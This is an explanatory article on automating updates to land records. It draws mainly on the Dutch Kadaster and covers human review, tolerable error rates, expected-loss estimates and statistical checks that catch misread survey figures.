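# Automated updating of land records: human review, tolerable error and audit before use

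## What land records contain and which parts are now automated

A cadastre is the official record of land parcels, with their boundaries, areas and identifying numbers, usually shown on a cadastral map. A land register is the official record of who owns each parcel and what rights or debts burden it, such as a mortgage or an easement (a right over someone else's land, such as a right of way). Some countries keep the two separate, while others combine them. The Netherlands does so through a single agency, Kadaster, and Russia does so under one federal law, *О государственной регистрации недвижимости* (2015), on the state registration of real estate.

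When an owner sells, builds on, borrows against or divides land, the records should be updated. An update here means one change written to the cadastre or the land register. Clerks and surveyors used to make every update by hand, but software now makes some and proposes others. How much an authority can leave to software depends partly on what an entry means in law.

### The line on the map and the boundary in law

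A Dutch decree in Staatsblad (1991), the official gazette, defines a parcel as a part of Dutch territory whose limits the agency has recorded with survey data, on the basis of its legal status. A parcel's shape therefore follows from the rights to the land. Hedges often run along parcel boundaries, but planting a new hedge does not by itself move the legal boundary.

The legal boundary comes from what buyer and seller agreed. Kadaster explains in a letter that only the parties and others with an interest know what changed hands, so only they can point out the new boundary to the surveyor. The line on the map is the agency's later drawing of that agreement. Boundary points on the Dutch map have a standard deviation of about 20 centimetres in towns and 40 in the countryside. The extract that owners can order, such as Kadaster's *Kadastrale kaart* (2023) for an address in Tiel, carries a notice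 that nobody can take reliable measurements from it. When neighbours dispute a boundary, surveyors go back to the measurements in the original field sketches. Kadaster is now rebuilding the whole map from these sketches with the help of machine learning.

A parcel's registered area is even less definitive. According to *Perceelsvorming* (2020), a memo on how Kadaster forms parcels, the area is merely derived from the boundary, and the Dutch civil code presumes that an area named in a sale is only an indication, which the land need not match. If the parties point out land that differs greatly in size from that in the deed, Kadaster asks the notary to look into repairing the deed.

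The existing map may be wrong, so a new line can match it exactly and still be in the wrong place, or differ from it by 30 centimetres and be right. To interpret an accuracy figure for boundaries, anyone judging the software needs to know what the boundaries were compared with.

### Registers with and without a guarantee

Countries also differ in whether the state guarantees what the register contains. In a "positive" system, the law protects a buyer who relied on an entry, even a mistaken one, and someone else bears the loss, perhaps the previous owner or the government. In a "negative" system, there is no such guarantee, so the deed and the facts behind it keep their force, and an entry that contradicts them may have little legal effect.

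The Netherlands has a negative system. According to the explanatory note in Staatsblad's *Besluit van 23 september 2014, houdende wijziging van het Kadasterbesluit* (2014), this means Dutch owners can transfer land before its boundaries are finally fixed in the cadastre, which makes sales quick and fairly simple. In Germany, the note's example of a positive system, an owner can transfer part of a property only after the new parcel boundaries are in the register.

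The Dutch government considered the German order of events but did not adopt it. It expected slower sales and later payment, and it saw a risk that builders would put new houses outside the boundaries drawn in advance. It remained open to the German order if technology could one day deliver accurate measurements very quickly and directly into the record, without a site visit.

Errors can still do harm in a negative system, because notaries, banks and buyers act on the record whether or not the state guarantees it. But the same wrong entry harms different people in a negative system than in a positive one, and an error rate that is tolerable in one register may be too high for another.

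### How a parcel becomes two

Before 2015, when a developer in the Netherlands sold plots from a large parcel, the map showed the undivided parcel until a surveyor had measured each plot, which could take a long time. Some plots could not be measured at all, and the register marked their formation as suspended. Around 30,000 transfers a year involved part of a parcel. The explanatory note in the Staatsblad gives the example of a site with 50 plots and mutual easements. By the time the developer sold plot 40, it carried notes of 39 earlier easements, although only those involving its neighbours were relevant to it.

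The remedy was an application named Splits, where an update now begins. The notary or the owner opens the existing parcel on a screen and sketches the new boundary. According to the ministry in Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister van Infrastructuur en Milieu van 3 november 2014* (2014), Splits checks the geometry of the sketch and blocks the request if the parcel cannot be divided along that line, for instance because the line runs into land registered to somebody else. If the request passes, the new parcels exist at once, without a clerk having to decide anything, and the applicant receives a receipt with a small map. The new parcels have their own numbers and provisional boundaries and areas.

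Splits cannot check whether the notary drew the line that the parties had in mind. *Zelf grenzen trekken bevalt goed*, an article from the Dutch notaries' professional body (KNB), reports that some notaries find it frightening to draw a boundary themselves, because they must rectify the deed if the boundary proves wrong. Such an error is discovered only when the surveyor measures the land, which may have to wait until the new houses are built.

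The deed comes next. It cites the new parcel numbers, and a person or a program has to extract the parcel, parties and rights from it. Under KIK, a joint project of Kadaster and the notaries, notaries submit deeds in fixed wording as far as possible, with the variable data in XML, a format that both people and machines can read. The update can then run automatically. Software has replaced the person who typed in the data, and it uses no machine learning because there is no free text to interpret.

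The data must then match the existing record. For example, the seller must be the registered owner, and the parcel number must still exist. Software does this well when both the data and the record have clean identifiers, because it only has to look them up. Older records are harder to match. *Artificial Intelligence in Cadastre* (2026), a systematic review of 79 studies, lists parcel matching and change monitoring among the tasks that still rely heavily on people.

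The decision to register may also follow a rule. If a deed transfers part of a parcel without a provisional boundary from Splits, it must come with a drawing, and the registrar refuses it if the drawing is missing. Software could apply that test. But the regulation in the Staatscourant also requires the drawing to be "to the satisfaction" of the registrar, who must judge whether a rough sketch is clear enough. When the registrar accepts the deed, Kadaster itself draws a boundary from the sketch. The map labels this an administrative boundary to distinguish it from the provisional boundaries drawn by the parties.

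The field survey follows the entry. Kadaster's *Bijlage 8 Programma van Eisen*, a set of requirements for contractors, describes who does what. For a parcel with provisional boundaries, a Kadaster surveyor meets the owners and records the boundary they point out. A contractor may do the measuring. The contractor also runs the calculations in software, where the measurements must pass statistical tests, then fits the new lines to the map, forms the parcels and proposes an area. A Kadaster employee checks the result and takes the final steps that change the registration. Software can take over much of the calculation and fitting, but the owners still have to point out the boundary.

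Once the survey has confirmed the boundary and area, Kadaster removes the provisional label and writes to the owner. Kadaster's *Bijwerking kadastrale registratie (nieuw gevormd perceel)* (2014), one such letter, asks the owner to check the enclosed data and states that no reply is needed if they are correct. Sending the letter is easy to automate, but the check depends on the owner reading it, and no reply can mean either that the data are right or that the letter went unread. Owners who find a mistake can object to the update or ask for a repair, and they have been able to do both electronically since a rule issued by Kadaster (2008).

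In the Dutch sequence, the software writes to the record early, based on a rule, but the entry carries a visible warning until somebody has checked it on the ground. Designers elsewhere could copy this feature.

### Reading, looking and deciding

The automation in these steps comes in kinds that fail in different ways, so it helps to keep them apart.

Kadaster processes about a million notarial deeds a year and is digitizing its archive of deeds back to 1832. Vos, Florijn and Spanjersberg (2025), in *Harnessing AI for Responsible Land Surveying and Administration*, describe the software that reads the archive. It cuts a scanned page of handwriting into lines, converts each line into characters, and searches the text for keywords that suggest an easement. Staff can correct the result in a viewer. The software typically fails by misreading a character or missing an easement whose wording the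 keywords don't cover. Kadaster therefore treats it as a support tool, and a person must review and confirm every result.

Other software looks for objects or changes in images. Vos and colleagues report that Kadaster uses aerial and satellite images to find new buildings, solar panels and asbestos roofs, though dark panels on dark roofs are still difficult to detect. France's tax administration also searches aerial photographs for buildings. Shadows and tarpaulins can cause errors, and even better models won't be able to tell from a photograph who owns the walls and fences in it. *Artificial Intelligence in Cadastre* describes the same limit in drone surveys, which generally capture only physically marked boundaries. The software's findings are usually leads for someone to follow up.

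Software that decides applications by rule, like Splits, applies conditions to structured data. It doesn't have to recognize anything, and it always gives the same answer for the same data. Its mistakes come from badly written rules or from wrong data already in the register, and they repeat in every case of the same type.

Russia's land agency, Rosreestr, has automated systems for both documents and images. "Eva", an assistant for registrars, checks the documents in an application, at the counter if needed, and flags risks to the registrar. According to one regional office, it should spot problems such as erasures and missing documents. The registrar still carries out the legal examination. The "smart cadastre", or "Umka", outlines buildings in aerial and satellite images. Rosreestr's Belgorod office says it then checks whether they appear in the property register and the state address register.

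Rosreestr itself makes large claims for both. According to its figures, reported in CNews' *Росреестр реализует пилотный проект по внедрению ИИ на основе опыта Аппарата Правительства* (2026), Eva cuts the legal examination from 35 minutes to 7 and raises a registrar's output from 10 packages of documents a day to 42. The figures do not include the number of wrong registrations before and after, so readers cannot tell whether registrars still catch as many errors in the shorter time.

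According to the same account, Umka has identified more than 17 million buildings and other structures in 81 regions. Of these, 48% have no entry in the cadastre, 26% have none within the parcel, 13% have a wrong area, 7% lack boundary data and 6% have no registered rights. These shares add up to 100%, which leaves no room for mistaken detections, and it is hard to believe that any method could make 17 million detections without a mistake. An earlier claim that Umka found 40,000 objects in one day, while manual work finds about 7,000 a year, also measures volume and not accuracy.

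Someone also has to follow up these leads. In May 2026 the head of Rosreestr told the upper house of parliament that municipal land inspection really works in only 8 regions and is a formality in 31 more, according to Kommersant's *В земле ищут резервы*.

### Counting mistakes

Evaluating such a system requires counting two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a change the software reports that did not happen or does not belong in the record. A false negative is a real change that the software fails to report. The table uses invented figures for a system that has reported 1,000 new buildings, grouped by confidence score, which is the software's estimate of how likely each report is to be right.

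| | Real new building | No new building | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported, high confidence | 780 | 20 | 800 |
| Reported, low confidence | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| All reported | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Not reported | 300 | not counted | – |

Precision is the share of reports that are right, here 900 out of 1,000, or 90%. Recall is the share of real changes that the software found, here 900 of 1,200 new buildings, or 75%. Checking the 1,000 reports gives only the precision. To find the 300 missed buildings, somebody has to check places where the software reported nothing. That costs more, and an agency that wants to report good results has little reason to do it.

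The two measures also trade off against each other. If the authority accepted only the high-confidence reports, precision would rise to 97.5% (780 of 800), but recall would fall to 65% (780 of 1,200).

People could instead review the updates. Under full review, a person checks every proposed update before it takes effect, as Kadaster's staff do with easements. Under exception review, often called "human on the loop", a person checks only the updates that the software or a rule has flagged. In the example, a person would check the 200 low-confidence updates, a fifth as many as under full review.

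Suppose the reviewer has a detection rate of 75%, meaning he catches three in four wrong updates, and never rejects a correct one. Under full review, he stops 75 of the 100 errors. The other 25 enter the record among 925 updates, a residual error rate of 2.7%. Under exception review, he sees only 80 of the errors and stops 60. The 20 he misses and the 20 he never sees leave 40 wrong updates out of 940, or 4.3%. Even a perfect reviewer could not bring that rate below 2.2%, because the 20 errors the software was confident about enter the record unreviewed. Neither form of review finds the 300 buildings that the software missed.

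All of this depends on how often the software is wrong, how reliable its confidence estimates are, and how many errors reviewers catch, which the authority has to measure for its own system. Even with those measurements, whoever designs or approves the system still has to decide how much of its output a person must review, how much error the register can tolerate given the legal effect of an entry, and what an audit must establish before the software may change the record.

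## Setting the error rate a legal register can tolerate

Kadaster sets a separate accuracy norm for each kind of entry, and Dutch law requires an outside expert to check the results every three years. Storm, Meijer and Knotters (2015) compared the norms with Kadaster's own measurements in the second of these audits, *Tweede externe audit van de Basisregistratie Kadaster*. The scores for rights and their holders cover only updates from 2008 to 2014.

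| Entry | Norm | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Right attached to the correct parcel | 100% | at least 99.9% |
| Correct type of right | 99.5% | at least 99.8% |
| Correct owner or other holder | 99.5% | at least 99.6% |
| Holder's personal details | 99.5% | at least 99.9% |
| Parcel number | 100% | 100% after rounding |
| Boundary within the survey manual's limits | 95% | 99.2% |
| Area within the survey manual's limits | 95% | 99.1% |

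Parcel references failed even though 99.9% were correct, while boundaries passed comfortably at 99.2%. The stricter standard for references makes sense because a reference to the wrong parcel can put a mortgage on somebody else's land, whereas a slightly misplaced boundary line on the map usually harms nobody.

A norm of 100% is hard to use as a tolerance because a single error breaks it. Kadaster missed it again in 2018–2021, with an average of 99.94%, according to *Wettelijke evaluatie Kadaster 2025*, a statutory evaluation of the agency (van der Vlist and de Man, 2026). At that rate, 600 references in every million are wrong. Whoever approves software has to decide whether 600 is acceptable, so they need a second number for the error rate they are prepared to tolerate.

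### What a single percentage hides

An accuracy percentage depends on what people count as an error. ISO 19157, the international standard for the quality of geographic data, distinguishes these elements:

- Completeness: whether objects are missing or surplus, such as a new house that is not on the map.
- Logical consistency: whether the data obey their own rules, for instance that parcels do not overlap.
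- Positional accuracy: how far a point or line lies from its true place.
- Thematic accuracy: whether classes and attributes are right, such as the use of a building.
- Temporal quality: whether dates are right and the data are up to date.

Kadaster also maintains the Dutch topographic register, which auditors judge on the same five points. In the audit for 2023, the register met the norms on everything except the completeness of buildings and relief, which fell short of 95% (Storm, Knotters and colleagues, 2024, *Wettelijke Audit BasisregistratieTopografie 2023*).

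An overall score can hide which kinds of error a register contains. The Dutch interior ministry's *Kwaliteitsinformatie Stelsel van Basisregistraties 2021* (2022) gives the 2021 scores for the country's most detailed topographic map: 96.6% for the presence or absence of objects, 99.6% for attributes, 99.8% for position and 100% for consistency. The overall score was 95.99%, and the shortfalls in the separate scores add up to almost exactly the missing 4%. Most of that 4% therefore comes from objects that are missing from the map or should not be on it. The score for position also allowed deviations of up to 5 metres, which would be far too much for a parcel boundary in a town.

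The error rate also depends on what the checkers compare the entry with. The ministry's overview distinguishes administrative reality, meaning the documents, from the actual situation. The norm for the Dutch population register is that 99% of the data are administratively correct, but only 97.4% of people lived at their registered address in 2021, and at 4.8% of addresses at least one registered person lived somewhere else.

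A land register can match its deeds and still be wrong about who owns the land. In both 2021 and 2024, Kadaster correctly copied data on rights and their holders from the deed in 99.7% of cases. That figure does not measure how many registered owners own their land because, as van der Vlist and de Man point out, somebody else may have inherited it, or acquired it through long possession, without registering the fact. Software that reads deeds cannot detect these unregistered changes, so its error tolerance should apply to how well the register matches the deed. The authority needs a separate measure of how well the register matches the facts.

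### Sorting errors by what they do

The table below is a rough guide to the kinds of error in land records. Their costs vary widely from case to case.

| Error | Usual cost | How easy to undo | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong attribute, such as a house number | A letter goes astray | Easy | The owner, fairly soon |
| Line in the wrong position | None, until someone builds or puts up a fence | Easy while the field measurements exist | A neighbour or surveyor |
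| Wrong area | A dispute over price or tax | Easy to recalculate, harder to get money back | A careful buyer |
| Two parcels with swapped numbers | A sale or mortgage on the wrong parcel | Hard after a sale | Perhaps nobody before the next sale |
| Wrong owner | A failed sale, or loss of the land | Depends on the law | The owner, if they look |
| Missing mortgage or easement | A bank loses its security, or a neighbour loses access | Hard once someone has bought the land | Often nobody for years |

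An owner who finds a wrong house number will probably complain, but one whose mortgage has been wrongly removed from the register has no reason to, and the bank may not check until the borrower stops paying. Errors of this kind can accumulate while the agency receives few complaints.

Swapped parcel numbers are also hard to see. Dutch software prevents duplicate parcel numbers, but Storm and colleagues note that two parcels can still be given each other's numbers, and each then looks normal on its own.

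Whether an error can be reversed can depend on the consent of the person who gained from it. The Greek cadastre allows the correction of certain "obvious errors", and Hellenic Cadastre's *Obvious Errors* lists among them a right accidentally left out when data was transferred from the final survey tables. If the missing right instead comes from a title in the old land registry, the holder shown in the cadastre must agree to the correction. Two omissions that look identical in the data may therefore take very different amounts of effort to correct.

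The tolerance can also depend on how certain an error is. Apostolopoulos, Kavvadas and Potsiou describe how Greek quality control separates entries that are definitely wrong from those that are possibly wrong. An authority can reasonably set a tolerance of zero for errors that a program can prove from the data, such as an empty mandatory field, because none of them needs to enter the register. The tolerances discussed below apply to the remaining errors.

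### How legal effect changes the tolerance

Suppose software draws a boundary 30 centimetres out of place on the Dutch map. The map is only an index to the register, and a surveyor can still recover the boundary from the field sketch, so the error does harm only if somebody relied on the drawn line in the meantime.

If software enters the wrong owner in a register that the state guarantees, the error is easy to correct at first. But if that person sells the land to a buyer who doesn't know of the mistake, and the law protects the buyer, the previous owner loses the land for good. Some countries, such as England, pay the previous owner an indemnity, which is compensation for a loss caused by a mistake in the register, but this does not return the land.

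In the Dutch negative system, the true owner has a better chance of keeping the land, though they may still lose a sale or have to pay a lawyer. An authority that guarantees its register therefore has a stronger reason to demand a low rate of entries that name the wrong owner.

The difference between the systems can shrink. Kadaster is working to make its records as complete and current as possible, and van der Vlist and de Man write that the Dutch system is taking on more and more features of a positive one. If buyers and banks respond by checking the deeds less often, each remaining error will do more damage. A 99.5% norm for owners that was adequate when people treated the register as an index may be too loose, even though the law has not changed.

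Kadaster released its cadastral map as open data in 2016, and use of the map has since grown tenfold, according to *Kwaliteitslabels op de Kadastrale kaart*, a presentation by two of the agency's staff (de Bourgraaf and Hagemans, 2023). Many of the new users assume they can take measurements from the map.

### Tolerances for position and area

The Dutch survey manual of 1996, the *Handleiding voor de Technische Werkzaamheden*, sets out statistical tests for measurements. Storm and colleagues explain that a simple test of one quantity has a 0.1% chance of rejecting a good measurement. The manual also defines a limit value, the size of error that the test has an 80% chance of catching.

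If measurement errors follow a normal distribution, these two settings fix the limit value at about 4.1 standard deviations. The test rejects differences above 3.3 standard deviations, and an error must be 0.8 standard deviations larger than that for the test to catch it four times in five. If the difference between two measurements of a boundary point has a standard deviation of 5 centimetres, the test rejects differences above about 16 centimetres, and the limit value is about 21 centimetres.

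Storm and colleagues consider a 20% chance of missing an error high for quality control, but say it may not matter if the limit value is far below the deviation that users care about. They advise choosing the settings by weighing the consequences of discarding good data against those of using bad data. The same reasoning applies to software. If an authority makes a check stricter, it will stop more errors but also reject more correct updates, which somebody then has to deal with.

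Kadaster now publishes a quality label for each boundary line on the map. The label gives a margin that should hold in 95% of cases, which for a normal distribution is about twice the standard deviation.

| Label | Margin on either side, in 95% of cases | Approximate standard deviation | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 10 cm | 5 cm | Survey |
| C | 20 cm | 10 cm | Survey |
| D | 40 cm | 20 cm | Map, in towns |
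| E | 80 cm | 40 cm | Map, in the countryside |

Label A does not appear on Kadaster's map yet. The agency is reserving the label for future innovations because its current data cannot meet the label's standard, according to EuroGeographics' *Defining quality for users of Cadastral Map open data in The Netherlands* (2023). About a tenth of boundaries now have survey quality, and Kadaster expects about 80% to have it once it has rebuilt the map from the field sketches.

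De Bourgraaf and Hagemans argue that the unknown variation in the map's quality is a bigger problem than the quality itself. They describe a municipality that ordered field sketches from Kadaster, combined them with the digital map and old accuracy codes, and ended up building its own cadastral map. With a quality label, a user can see that a line may be 80 centimetres out and order the field sketch only when that error matters.

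This gives designers an alternative to rejecting imprecise updates. The software can enter the line with a wide margin, and the authority can tolerate it because users can see that it is imprecise. However, Kadaster's labels also come from an algorithm. If it gave label B to a boundary that should have had an E, users would trust the line more than if it had no label, so the labels need their own error tolerance.

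Kadaster always fits a new boundary to the large-scale topographic map, even when this moves an accurately measured line and gives it a worse label. The agency does this to keep the map consistent and the areas in proportion. Software that left the line where the surveyor measured it would be more accurate but would break Kadaster's rules, and a test of accuracy alone would miss the violation.

A margin that holds in 95% of cases doesn't limit how large the errors can be in the other 5%. If errors follow a normal distribution, a boundary with label D will almost never be more than a metre out. But mistakes such as a misread digit don't follow that distribution, and they can put a line tens of metres away. A tolerance for position should include both a margin for ordinary errors and a much lower permitted rate of gross errors.

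The 95% norm is also too far below actual performance to give early warning. The share of correct areas was 99.1% in the 2015 audit and 98.2% in the ministry's figures for 2021. If the two measurements are comparable, the error rate doubled, from 0.9% to 1.8%, and Kadaster still met the norm easily.

The tolerance for area should depend on the parcel. On a town plot of 20 by 30 metres, a shift of 20 centimetres in one of the long sides changes the area by 6 square metres, or 1%. On a field of 200 by 300 metres, a shift of 40 centimetres in a long side changes the area by 120 square metres, but only 0.2%. A limit in square metres would therefore be too strict for the field or too loose for the plot, and a percentage limit would have the opposite problem. It makes more sense to derive the permitted difference from the length of the boundaries and their margins, and then consider the land's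 value.

### Putting a price on each kind of error

An authority can compare such different errors by estimating the expected loss per update. It multiplies the rate of each kind of error by its average cost and adds up the results. The rates and costs in this example are invented.

| Error | Rate | Average cost | Expected loss per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong address | 0.5% | 50 | 0.25 |
| Shifted boundary | 0.2% | 2,000 | 4 |
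| Wrong owner | 0.01% | 100,000 | 10 |
| Total | 0.71% | | 14.25 |

Recording the wrong owner is the rarest error, but it causes 70% of the loss. Eliminating every wrong address would raise accuracy from 99.29% to 99.79% but save the authority only 0.25 per update. Halving the number of wrong owners would save 5 per update, although accuracy would rise by only 0.005 percentage points.

A more accurate system can be worse. A hypothetical competitor with 0.1% wrong addresses, 0.1% shifted boundaries and 0.02% wrong owners would be 99.78% accurate, so it would win a tender that compared only accuracy. But its expected loss would be 22.05 per update, more than 50% higher than the first system's.

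The calculation also works in reverse. If the authority will accept a loss of 1 per update from each kind of error, it can divide 1 by the cost of that error to find the rate it can tolerate. This gives 2% of updates for wrong addresses, 0.05% for shifted boundaries and 0.001%, or one in 100,000, for wrong owners. Rates that low are very hard to confirm by testing, which is a good reason to have a person review changes of owner even when the software seems to handle them well.

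The cost column is the weak point. Most wrong-owner errors would cost little because somebody corrects the entry before anyone relies on it, but a few would cause a family to lose its home. The average cost depends on how many errors last long enough to do harm, so it falls if the agency finds them sooner. An authority that doesn't know these figures should try a range of costs and see whether its decision changes. In the example, wrong-owner errors remain the largest item as long as their average cost exceeds 40,000.

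An expected loss also does not show how the loss is distributed. Ten thousand people losing 10 each and one person losing 100,000 add up to the same total, but few people would regard them as equally bad. Where victims receive no compensation, an authority may want a stricter limit on errors that record the wrong owner than expected loss alone would suggest.

### Should software only have to match a clerk?

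It would be simpler to require only that software make no more mistakes than the clerks it replaces. If the clerks' error rate was acceptable, it seems odd to reject a program with a lower one, since that would leave more errors in the register.

Few people know how many mistakes the clerks made. The Dutch figures are fairly good for recent updates, because Kadaster checks at least 5% of the changed data for each office and each employee. But the auditors relied on documents and interviews, and did not recheck the entries. Software also already did part of the work being scored, so the scores don't measure human error alone.

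Nobody knows the error rate for rights and holders entered before 2008. Between the start of 2008 and October 2015, 40% of the objects in the cadastre changed. Storm and colleagues calculated that, in a very optimistic scenario, every object would have changed by 2027, and the checks on updates would then cover the whole register. In practice, some land hardly ever changes hands, while other land does so often. Even if every object had the same chance of changing each year, about a quarter would be unchanged at the end of 2027.

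In 2024 Kadaster received 16,782 repair requests and upheld 10,646. These figures cannot serve as an error rate for clerks, because the requests may concern entries of any age and people only report errors they notice.

Even if the error rate for clerks is reliably known, software with the same rate could do more harm, because it repeats the same mistake wherever the same conditions occur. Clerks' mistakes are mostly scattered, because they come from tiredness or misreading a name.

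In the Greek cadastre, a mistake spread over a whole district. *Towards Automated Cadastral Map Improvement* (2025) compares the cadastral map of Stavraki, in Ioannina, with a more accurate municipal survey from 2001. Across 500 matching points in 7 square kilometres, the average difference was 3 centimetres east to west but 50 centimetres north to south. The points in a large ring around the centre had rotated counter-clockwise together, while errors in the centre were smaller and more random.

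The likely cause is a wrong coordinate transformation in 2005, when the cadastre took in the data from the 2001 survey. Local surveyors had suspected this. Presumably a person chose the wrong settings and software then applied them to every point, so the case is hard to classify as either human or machine error. But automation multiplies errors of this sort, and this one was still on the map twenty years later.

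Shared errors like this one can easily pass checks. Most of the differences in Stavraki would probably fit within the 80 centimetre margin of the Dutch label E. Neighbouring parcels that move together also still fit each other, so a program that looks for gaps and overlaps may find nothing wrong. The pattern showed up only in a comparison with an independent survey.

The study's other area, Kefalari in Kastoria, had much larger errors. Compared with a land distribution plan from 1978, the cadastral map was 8.82 metres out on average and more than 65 metres at worst, with the largest errors in the south. Gross mistakes in positioning and digitizing the old plan probably caused these errors. The researchers also had to scan the plan and stretch it to fit, which could explain some of the difference, but hardly 65 metres. Neither area provides an error rate for Greece as a whole, and *Towards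 Automated Cadastral Map Improvement* describes the Ioannina area as already known for its inaccuracies.

Shared errors are easier to repair than scattered ones once somebody has found them. The researchers used clustering algorithms, which group similar data points, to find zones where the map had shifted in the same way. An agency could then correct a whole zone at once instead of looking up each error. This works only if nobody has acted on the wrong entries in the meantime, because correcting the transformation moves a boundary line back but doesn't move a house that was built to the wrong line.

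An average error rate is a poor guide to what a register can tolerate, as an invented example shows. Suppose clerks enter the wrong owner in one of every 10,000 updates. In a register with a million updates a year, that makes about 100 wrong owners, and the number will rarely exceed 130. Now suppose a program makes no scattered mistakes, but each year there is a 1% chance that a faulty rule assigns the wrong owner in 10,000 updates. Its long-run average is also 100 a year, so its expected loss is the same.

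In most years, however, the program would make no mistakes and look far better than the clerks. Then, in one bad year, it would record almost as many wrong owners as the number of repair requests of every kind that Kadaster upheld in 2024. At a cost of 100,000 each, the damage would be 1 billion instead of the usual 10 million. Few agencies have the staff or money to deal with that, and people would keep buying and selling the land in the meantime.

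Kadaster has recognized part of this problem. It told the evaluators that its quality measurements should be used both to detect errors and to check whether each one is a sign of many more. A clerk's typing mistake is usually isolated, but when software makes an error, the agency should assume there are more until it has searched for other cases with the same cause.

The Dutch norms contain no separate numerical limit for entries made by software. If any other land authority has published one, it is not widely known. An authority that applies its norm for clerks to software should at least also limit how many updates a single fault can affect before somebody would discover it. It could do this by releasing updates in small batches and checking a sample of each batch against the deeds or an independent survey before releasing the next.

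## Building automatic checks that catch errors without a person

Checking samples against deeds or a new survey takes people and time, so an authority will want software to find as many errors as possible first. Software can find an error when the same fact is recorded more than once, for instance in a second measurement or another register, or when the data must obey a rule. No program can show that an entry is wrong if the fact is recorded only once and the entry breaks no rule.

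Kadaster relies heavily on repeated facts in Kadastrale Kaart Next ("cadastral map next"), its programme for rebuilding the Dutch map from about five million scanned field sketches. In these sketches, usually drawn by hand and not to scale, surveyors recorded the distances between boundary points, building corners and other marks. The written distances are more precise than the present map, because draughtsmen drew the map from them on paper at scales of 1:1,000 or 1:2,000. *Rebuilding the Cadastral Map of The Netherlands* (van den Heuvel, Vestjens and colleagues, 2021) gives an expected standard deviation of about 5 centimetres for the new map, far below that of the present one.

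Research started in 2017, and production started in 2023 with two Indian companies. Kadaster forecast that production would take five years. The work involves reading the sketches, linking them, adjusting the measurements in large networks and fitting the old map to the result.

### Reading lines and handwritten numbers

*Rebuilding the Cadastral Map of The Netherlands*, by Franken, Florijn and colleagues, describes the software that reads the scans. JPEG compression blurs fine pen strokes in the scans, so a neural network (a program that learns patterns from examples) first cleans up the image. Another network marks the pixels that belong to lines, and two conventional algorithms turn those pixels into segments and join the segments into whole lines.

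The software then looks for handwritten numbers. Surveyors wrote them at all angles and often so close together that rectangular boxes around them would overlap, so the network marks the outline of each number. The software discards any outline it cannot connect to a line or point, which removes some false detections. Another network reads the digits. The developers trained it on 550,000 labelled measurements and parcel numbers, and added an upside-down copy of each so that the network would learn which way up a number is.

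Franken and colleagues report these results before human correction:

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Marking the pixels of lines | F-score 0.84 |
| Finding the numbers | F-score 0.85 |
| Reading the numbers | F-score 0.88 |
| Finding where a measured line starts | about 80% correct, not formally evaluated |

An F-score combines precision and recall into one figure between 0 and 1. The scores are from 2021 and have probably improved, because Kadaster switches to a retrained network when it outperforms the earlier ones, according to *Cadastral map next*, an entry in the Dutch government's online Algorithm Register.

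A reading score of 0.88 means the software got roughly one number in eight wrong, or about six on a sketch with 50 numbers. If the errors were independent, it would read all 50 correctly on only about one sketch in 600.

Errors also spread from one task to the next. If the software misses a line, it may attach the numbers on that line to a different one. Kadaster's prototype therefore had a person check every step, correcting the lines before the software looked for numbers and the numbers before it worked out the geometry. The software cuts each number out of the sketch and puts it in a table next to the software's reading of it, so that a person can skim the rows and fix the wrong readings with a few keystrokes.

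In June 2024 the Algorithm Register entry instead described a "human on the loop". If Kadaster has really moved from checking every step to checking only deviations, catching errors depends much more on how well the software detects deviations.

Hagemans, Busink and colleagues (2021), in *Rebuilding the Cadastral Map of The Netherlands (Cadastral Map 'Next')*, concluded from the pilots that Kadaster could rebuild the map with "up to 80%" automation. They did not specify whether this is a share of tasks, sketches or working hours. Working hours seem most likely, because the developers repeatedly timed a small group of users and improved whichever task took longest. In any case, the figure measures labour saved, not accuracy, and is unrelated to the 80% of boundaries that Kadaster expects to reach survey quality, up from about 10% now.

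### Placing and linking the sketches

The reading step produces a small drawing to scale that could lie anywhere in the country. The parcel numbers on the sketch narrow the search to a few parcels on the existing map. The software then compares the length of every line in the drawing with the length of every line on that part of the map. Each pair of lines of equal length implies a shift and rotation of the drawing. The true matches all imply nearly the same shift and rotation, while accidental matches imply many different ones, so the software looks for the largest cluster.

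This method placed 87% of sketches correctly in towns but only 52% in the countryside, probably because towns have more buildings, whose corners are easy to match. Most of the misplaced sketches were close to where they belonged, so people could move them quickly.

The software links neighbouring sketches by treating points from different sketches as the same point if they lie within a set distance of each other. It links points to satellite (GPS) measurements in the same way. However, Kadaster told companies in a market survey that some areas have sketches with no usable link to control points, which are points with accurately known coordinates.

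Linking points by distance can go wrong where two different points lie close together, such as a fence post and the corner of a shed. Kadaster therefore treats each link as a measurement that may be wrong, and tests it along with the distances.

### How a redundant measurement exposes a misread number

Suppose three points A, B and C lie on a straight line, and the surveyor recorded AB = 12.40 m, BC = 7.35 m and AC = 19.75 m. Any two of these distances fix the points' relative positions, so the third is redundant. AB plus BC minus AC should be zero, and any difference from zero is the misclosure.

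If the errors in the distances are independent and each has a standard deviation of 0.03 m, the misclosure has a standard deviation of 0.03 × √3, or 0.052 m. The test divides the misclosure by this figure. With the Dutch survey manual's false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it rejects the measurements if the result is above 3.3 or below −3.3.

Now suppose the software reads 7.35 as 1.35, because a handwritten 7 can look like a 1. The misclosure is 6 metres and the test value about 115, so the software catches the error without needing a confidence score for the digit. Smaller misreadings are harder to catch:

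| 7.35 read as | Error | Test value | Chance of catching it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.35 | 6.00 m | 115 | practically certain |
| 7.85 | 0.50 m | 9.6 | practically certain |
| 7.55 | 0.20 m | 3.8 | 71% |
| 7.45 | 0.10 m | 1.9 | 9% |
| 7.40 | 0.05 m | 1.0 | 1% |

The three distances in the example add up exactly, so the test values follow directly from the misreading. Real distances rarely do, and their small random errors can push the misclosure over the limit or keep it below. The last column allows for these errors.

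In this example, the test catches an error of 4.1 × 0.052 m, or about 0.21 m, four times in five. This is the survey manual's limit value, which geodesists call the smallest detectable error, or minimal detectable bias. If the software misreads only the last digit, the error is at most 0.09 m, and the test will nearly always miss it.

The precision figure is reliable only if the software read all the numbers correctly. The calculation could rate a boundary point as accurate to within 10 centimetres, the margin of Kadaster's label B, even though it used a misread number that is 20 centimetres off.

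The test also can't identify which distance is wrong. The misclosure is 6 metres whether BC is 6 metres too short, AB is 6 metres too short or AC is 6 metres too long. Least squares, the standard method for reconciling measurements that disagree, can't identify it either. Because the three distances have the same precision, it changes each by 2 metres, to 14.40, 3.35 and 17.75. The new distances add up, but all three are wrong. When the test fails, software should therefore hold the update and not store the adjusted values.

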